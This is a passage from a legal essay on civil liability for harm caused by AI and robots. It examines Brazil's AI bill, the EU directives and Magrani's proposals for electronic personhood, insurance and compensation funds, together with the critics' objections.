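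Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover a person unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm, or a business that loses money. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the AI did, and they could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

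### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, has not yet become law. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024), and it moved to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president said that the text was still in preparation and depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The vote was then postponed until after the elections, Startupi reported in July (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

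Mulholland compares the Senate's version with the original draft by a commission of jurists, who proposed a mixed regime. Suppliers and operators of high-risk AI would be strictly liable. For other systems, the law would presume fault, but a company could avoid liability by proving that it had been careful. The consumer code would still protect consumers. The duty to repair harm would apply whatever the system's degree of autonomy.

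This is a serious alternative to Magrani's rule. In the sensor example, a presumption of fault would still lead the company to add the sensor, and the company would have to produce the evidence. Victims would bear the last 40 reais in return for a lighter burden on developers, which may be acceptable for systems that can do little damage. The draft's own weakness is that it made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable only to the extent of their participation in the harm, so a victim might have had to argue about shares before receiving the full amount.

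The Senate's version drops the mixed regime. Articles 35 and 36 leave consumer claims under the consumer code and other claims under the Civil Code and special laws. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva had defended a similar approach in 2019, arguing that new technological questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions and that judges can usually interpret existing rules to cover them. The case of the home-care robot supports their view, since the injured visitor had good claims under decades-old rules.

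Mulholland objects that the bill states the obvious and leaves judges to decide causation and divide liability case by case. She also thinks that separating liability from risk classes removes companies' incentive to assess dangers in advance and serves economic interests opposed to stricter rules. Her point about incentives seems overstated for consumer products, where strict liability already makes companies pay for harm from defects. It is stronger elsewhere, because a company cannot know beforehand whether a court will apply the Civil Code's risk clause or require proof of fault.

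Article 37 would help the victim by requiring a judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim were at a disadvantage or the way the AI works made proof excessively burdensome. The consumer code only permits a reversal. The visitor found unconscious at the foot of the stairs could then require each of the three suppliers to disprove its part in her fall. Mulholland welcomes the article but criticises it for not defining how difficult the proof must be.

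Autonomy, which made no difference in the jurists' draft, reappears in article 36. A court would have to consider the system's level of autonomy, its degree of risk and the nature of the parties when deciding which liability regime applies. The article does not specify whether greater autonomy favors strict or fault-based liability. A judge could treat a highly autonomous system as a risky activity and impose strict liability. But the manufacturer's lawyer could cite Magrani's remark that human responsibility diminishes as machines become more independent, and argue that the claimant should have to prove fault.

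## 2018 to 2026: electronic personhood, insurance and compensation funds

Magrani wanted manufacturers to be liable only until machines became much more independent. For that later stage, he considered electronic personhood, under which the machine itself would owe the compensation and an insurance policy or a fund would pay it. He took the idea from the European Parliament's 2017 resolution and discussed it in his 2018 book and his 2019 article.

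### What he wrote in 2018 and 2019

In the book, Magrani wrote that the law should consider giving intelligent robots legal personality, because they were becoming more autonomous. He quoted the American law professor David Vladeck, who had suggested in 2014 that one solution for driverless cars would be to treat them as persons and make them insure themselves. More people, including the car's owner, would then help fund the insurance, which Vladeck thought might be fairer than charging only the car's creators.

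The other main work Magrani cited in support was a 2009 Brazilian book by Marco Aurélio de Castro. Castro argued that the law has no clear concept of a person and already applies the word to companies. He thought that a machine showing the abilities on which human legal personality rests, such as learning, choosing and understanding, should logically have the same status, whatever goes on inside it. He proposed three grades of legal capacity, loosely modelled on those for people. Some robots would have no capacity and no moral responsibility. Others would have limited capacity, and a human would supervise them and intervene in their most critical decisions. The most advanced would have the full capacity of an adult.

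Using these grades of capacity to decide who pays raises a difficulty. Just as parents usually pay for harm done by a young child, a robot's owner or maker would presumably still pay for harm done by a robot in the lowest grade. A robot in the highest grade would owe the money itself, but Castro's test concerns what a machine can do, so a robot could reach that grade without owning anything.

In his 2018 book, Magrani wrote that the reasons for electronic personhood were not yet present, because nobody had developed "strong AI", a machine with general intelligence. He also quoted the American scholar Lawrence Solum, who had argued in 1992 that nobody could settle the question until daily life with AI made it urgent. Magrani held the same view in the 2019 article, where he repeated that the reasons "are not there yet". He was slightly less definite about timing, since he had mentioned personhood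 as a possibility for the near future in the book but only for "the future" in the article. But he added that "we cannot reject this recommendation, as a future regulation", depending on how autonomous AI became.

His summary of Parliament's position became less accurate. Parliament had only asked the Commission to examine the idea of a legal status for robots, as the last item on a list. In the book he reported that Parliament had proposed considering such a status in the long term. In the article he left out both qualifications and wrote that Parliament had "proposed the introduction of a specific legal status for smart robots".

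Magrani's book presents a passage from the committee's 2016 draft as the resolution's text on liability. The draft would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", and would have allowed robots to receive investments, donations and payments for their services through a fund. The version that Parliament adopted omitted the rights and the income, and provided only for electronic persons to be responsible for the damage they caused. Magrani often discusses rights for robots together with liability for the harm they do, which fits the draft better than the resolution.

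### The footnote on limited legal subjectivity

Magrani went further in footnote 15 than in the article's main text. He answered critics who object to comparing an AI with a natural person. He wrote that if the law recognised that an AI expresses "a centre of interests", this would be more than enough to give it legal subjectivity and at least some rights. He thought nothing would prevent such a step "as a mid-term regulation", and that full personhood might follow later.

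In both the main text and the footnote, Magrani holds that full personhood should wait. The two passages can also just about be reconciled on the timing of limited subjectivity, which the main text mentions as a future possibility. But the test in the main text is autonomy, which machines did not yet have to a sufficient degree, while the footnote requires only that an AI express a centre of interests. Magrani does not explain what an AI's interests are or whether any machine of 2019 had them.

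Whether a limited status makes sense depends partly on one's theory of personhood. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor distinguish "singularist" theories, which treat personhood as one indivisible status, from "clustered" theories, which treat it as a bundle of separable rights and duties. The argument in footnote 15 depends on a clustered theory. There is some precedent in Brazilian law, where a dead person's estate can sue and be sued without being a full legal person.

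Magrani expected limited subjectivity to help guarantee compensation and avoid distributed irresponsibility, but giving an AI rights does not ensure either result. Souza (2020), in *Dilemas atuais do conceito jurídico de personalidade*, starts from the classical principle that making something a legal person is not the same as protecting it more. It is not the same as protecting victims either. An estate is worth suing because it contains property, and an injured person could not get compensation from an AI that had a few rights but no money.

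### How a victim would be paid

The money would come from the kinds of compulsory insurance or fund that Parliament had listed, which Magrani summarised. After an accident, the victim would claim on the insurance or be reimbursed by the fund. (The English article has the injured party "take out the insurance", but the Portuguese original makes clear that the victim draws on a policy that already exists.)

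In footnote 10, Magrani called the type of insurance and who should pay for it "still an open question". He then wrote that companies would bear the burden "in this case", which seems to refer to the fund. He also mentioned private funds and other alternatives without analysing them.

The way contributions are set would affect manufacturers' incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose ten manufacturers each have 10,000 home-care robots in use, and injuries cost an average of 100 reais per robot per year. A flat annual fee of 100 reais per robot would cover that cost, apart from administration. Now suppose one manufacturer could halve the injuries from its own robots by spending 30 reais a year on each. If it had to compensate its own victims, it would spend the 30 reais to save 50. Under the flat fee, the saving would be spread over all 100,000 robots, so the fee would fall by only 5 reais. The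 manufacturer would pay a total of 125 reais per robot instead of 100, so it would probably not invest in the improvement.

In the book, Magrani warned that new rules should not produce widespread irresponsibility among manufacturers and service providers. In the article, he worried that the arrangement could become "a convenient tool" for companies to set aside their responsibility to consumers. He proposed continuous debate about ethical principles and good governance of the data that robots use, but this would not change manufacturers' incentives. Higher fees for robots with worse safety records would help more, as would letting the fund recover its payments from the manufacturer of a defective robot.

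### What personhood would add

If insurance or a fund already pays the victim, it is hard to see what personhood adds. Brazil's former compulsory motor insurance, DPVAT, compensated road accident victims without making cars legal persons. Under a 1974 law, it paid fixed sums to people who were injured, and to the families of those killed, on proof of the accident and the harm. Victims did not have to show that a driver was at fault, and could claim even if nobody had identified the vehicle.

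Personhood might change who owes the money. Suppose a home-care robot has a fund of 50,000 reais and breaks a visitor's hip, causing her a loss of 200,000. If the robot is the only debtor, she is left 150,000 short. If the manufacturer must pay the rest, she recovers the full amount, but she could have claimed it all from the manufacturer in the first place. Parliament had proposed limiting liability only for damage to property, so under its plan someone other than the robot would still have had to cover most of her loss.

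Personhood would also not solve the problem of causation that led Magrani to consider it. If the law made the robot, the lights and the stair gate in the earlier example electronic persons, the visitor found unconscious at the foot of the stairs could sue all three, but she still could not prove which one had caused her fall. A fund could help her only if its rules allowed payment without that proof. The rules would also have to set how much evidence she needs that a device was involved at all, since she may simply have tripped.

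A better argument for personhood is convenience for victims. On an undated page, *Research results and conference talks on legal personality 2.0*, the Vienna university of applied sciences FHWien gives easier access to justice, combined with liability insurance, as a central argument for electronic personhood. A victim could claim against the registered robot without first finding out who built it, wrote its software and updated it. This would be a real benefit, but a public register and a right to claim directly from the insurer would provide most of it. The same research usually rules out legal personality for avatars because they have no money of their own.

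That objection suggests that personhood might be useful for a software agent that earns fees, holds them in an account, and continues to operate after the company that launched it has closed. Treating the agent as a debtor would be one way to give its victims access to that money. The robots Magrani discusses, by contrast, have makers and owners. He made personhood depend on autonomy, but for compensation it seems to matter more whether the machine has assets and whether anyone else is left to sue.

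### The objections

In 2018 more than 150 experts from 14 countries signed an open letter against Parliament's proposal. Magrani reports their view that existing robots have no moral standing and should not have rights. He largely agreed about the robots of the time, but replied that computational intelligence "can grow exponentially" and that robots might therefore become substantially autonomous within years. A stronger reply would have been that a legal status designed only for compensation does not require moral standing, since the law already lets companies own property and pay debts even though they have no feelings or conscience.

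The signatories also made a legal argument, which Magrani did not discuss, that the company is a poor model for robots because a company has people who represent and direct it. A supporter could answer that the law might provide for a human administrator for each robot, as it does for an estate. This seems workable, but the administrator would need money to pay claims, and that money would again have to come from the manufacturer, the owner or an insurer.

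In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), the Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo argued that scholars and policymakers often confuse legal agency with legal personhood, a distinction that bears on footnote 15. A machine with legal agency could, for example, make a contract that binds its owner without having rights or debts itself. Pagallo recommended considering new forms of agency for AI in contracts and business law, but rejected full personhood for the foreseeable future. Magrani quoted this passage in support of keeping the question open. The passage supports new forms of accountability, but it mainly concerns business dealings and is of little help to someone injured by a robot.

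Pagallo had also described, in a 2013 book that Magrani cites, a way to attach money to a robot without making it a person. In ancient Rome, an enslaved person could manage a sum called a *peculium* despite not being a legal person, and the master's liability for the resulting business debts could be limited to that sum. A modern version would set aside money for a robot's transactions. The precedent is disturbing, and for injuries it has the same weakness as any limited fund, but it shows that the law can attach a fund to a robot without making the robot a legal person.

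The Brazilian jurist Sergio Avila Negri criticised the comparison with companies more directly. In *Robot as Legal Person* (2021), he found two kinds of argument in the debate on Parliament's proposal, one that describes robots in human terms and a pragmatic one that relies mainly on the corporate model. He argued that the pragmatic one neglects that model's problems. Magrani knew of at least one of them, since he worried about companies evading responsibility. When owners leave a company with too little money to pay its debts, creditors may have to persuade a court to disregard its separate legal personality. Victims of an underfunded robot would face the same extra dispute with its manufacturer.

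Other Brazilian writers class AI as a thing and see no sufficient basis in Brazilian law for electronic personhood. Magrani could accept that as a description of current law, because he himself wrote that the law does not recognise AI as a subject. Victims still have a remedy if AI is classed as a thing, since the Civil Code and the consumer code already make people and companies liable for harm done by things. The Brazilian article *Inteligência artificial e direito* (2025) concludes that existing civil law is adequate without a new liability regime. That may be too optimistic about cases like the fall on the stairs, but a better rule of proof or a compensation fund would address those cases without changing AI's legal status.

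### The European Union turns away from the idea

In November 2019, two months after Magrani's article appeared, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its report on liability for AI and other new technologies. The group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, because the law could generally attribute the harm they cause to existing people or organisations. Where it could not, the group preferred new laws directed at people. It also pointed out that an electronic person would need funds of its own, which would in effect cap liability, and expected claimants to try to avoid the cap by suing those behind the machine.

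The group proposed other remedies for the problems that worried Magrani. Operators of certain risky technologies would be strictly liable, and some would have to carry insurance. Suppliers who had cooperated on a package of connected products would be jointly liable if the victim could show that at least one part had caused the harm in a way that gave rise to liability, even if she could not tell which one. The visitor on the stairs would benefit only if the three suppliers had worked together and she could show that at least one of their devices was to blame. The group also saw a role for compensation funds, mainly for victims who had a valid claim but could not collect the money.

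Parliament abandoned electronic personhood in a resolution of 20 October 2020. It considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, with compensation for death or injury capped at two million euros, and opposed using a publicly financed EU fund to fill gaps in insurance. Magrani had described electronic personhood as the path that Parliament suggested for smart robots. After the resolution he could no longer cite Parliament's support, but his own argument from future autonomy did not depend on it.

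Some American legislators have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Utah, where an AI now prescribes acne treatments, passed a law in 2024 that forbids its public bodies from granting or recognising it.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In *Persona Ex Machina*, Mejia (2025) makes an argument close to Magrani's. Mejia writes that the more independent machines become, the less the law can attribute their acts to owners and users, and that ordinary liability rules cannot apply to the machines themselves because they are not persons. The second point is correct, but a victim can still sue the manufacturer under strict product liability, which does not require a court to treat the machine's act as the manufacturer's own.

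*Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2025), an article in an Italian law journal, describes how social and technological change has made the classical concept of legal personality more nuanced, while the law still treats even the most advanced AI as an object. The Budapest university ELTE summarised a December 2025 debate on the subject in *The legal status of AI* (2025). One speaker argued that companies became legal persons because people needed to manage collective assets and limit liability, and that AI creates no comparable "urgent social constraint". Magrani had quoted a similar test of urgency from Solum. Another speaker, Réka Pusztahelyi, warned against basing legal rights on people's affection for machines, such as soldiers' attachment to robots that have saved their lives.

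In Brazil, the liability rules for AI that Mulholland compared in 2026 would all make an existing person or company the debtor.

### Magrani since 2020

No later statement by Magrani on electronic personhood has turned up in Portuguese or English, so it is unclear whether he still holds the view he published in 2019. The later statements that have turned up are about company practice and regulation. His newspaper article *Inteligência Artificial responsável* (2021) recommends that companies reduce the risks of AI by hiring people with varied skills and experience.

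In April 2022 Magrani gave an interview about Brazil's plans for an AI law. Information Management published it as *Para regulação de Inteligência Artificial ser eficiente, é preciso mapear uso* (2022). A commission of jurists was about to examine three bills. Magrani criticised the one the Chamber of Deputies had already passed for involving too little public debate and failing to define AI properly. He wanted Brazil to follow international practice and look at how European lawmakers were matching companies' duties to the risks of each technology. He also wanted the law to distinguish between sectors such as health, industry and education, and assign "different responsibilities" where necessary. By this he may have meant duties to prevent harm as well as duties to pay for it. He did not mention legal status for machines, insurance or compensation funds.
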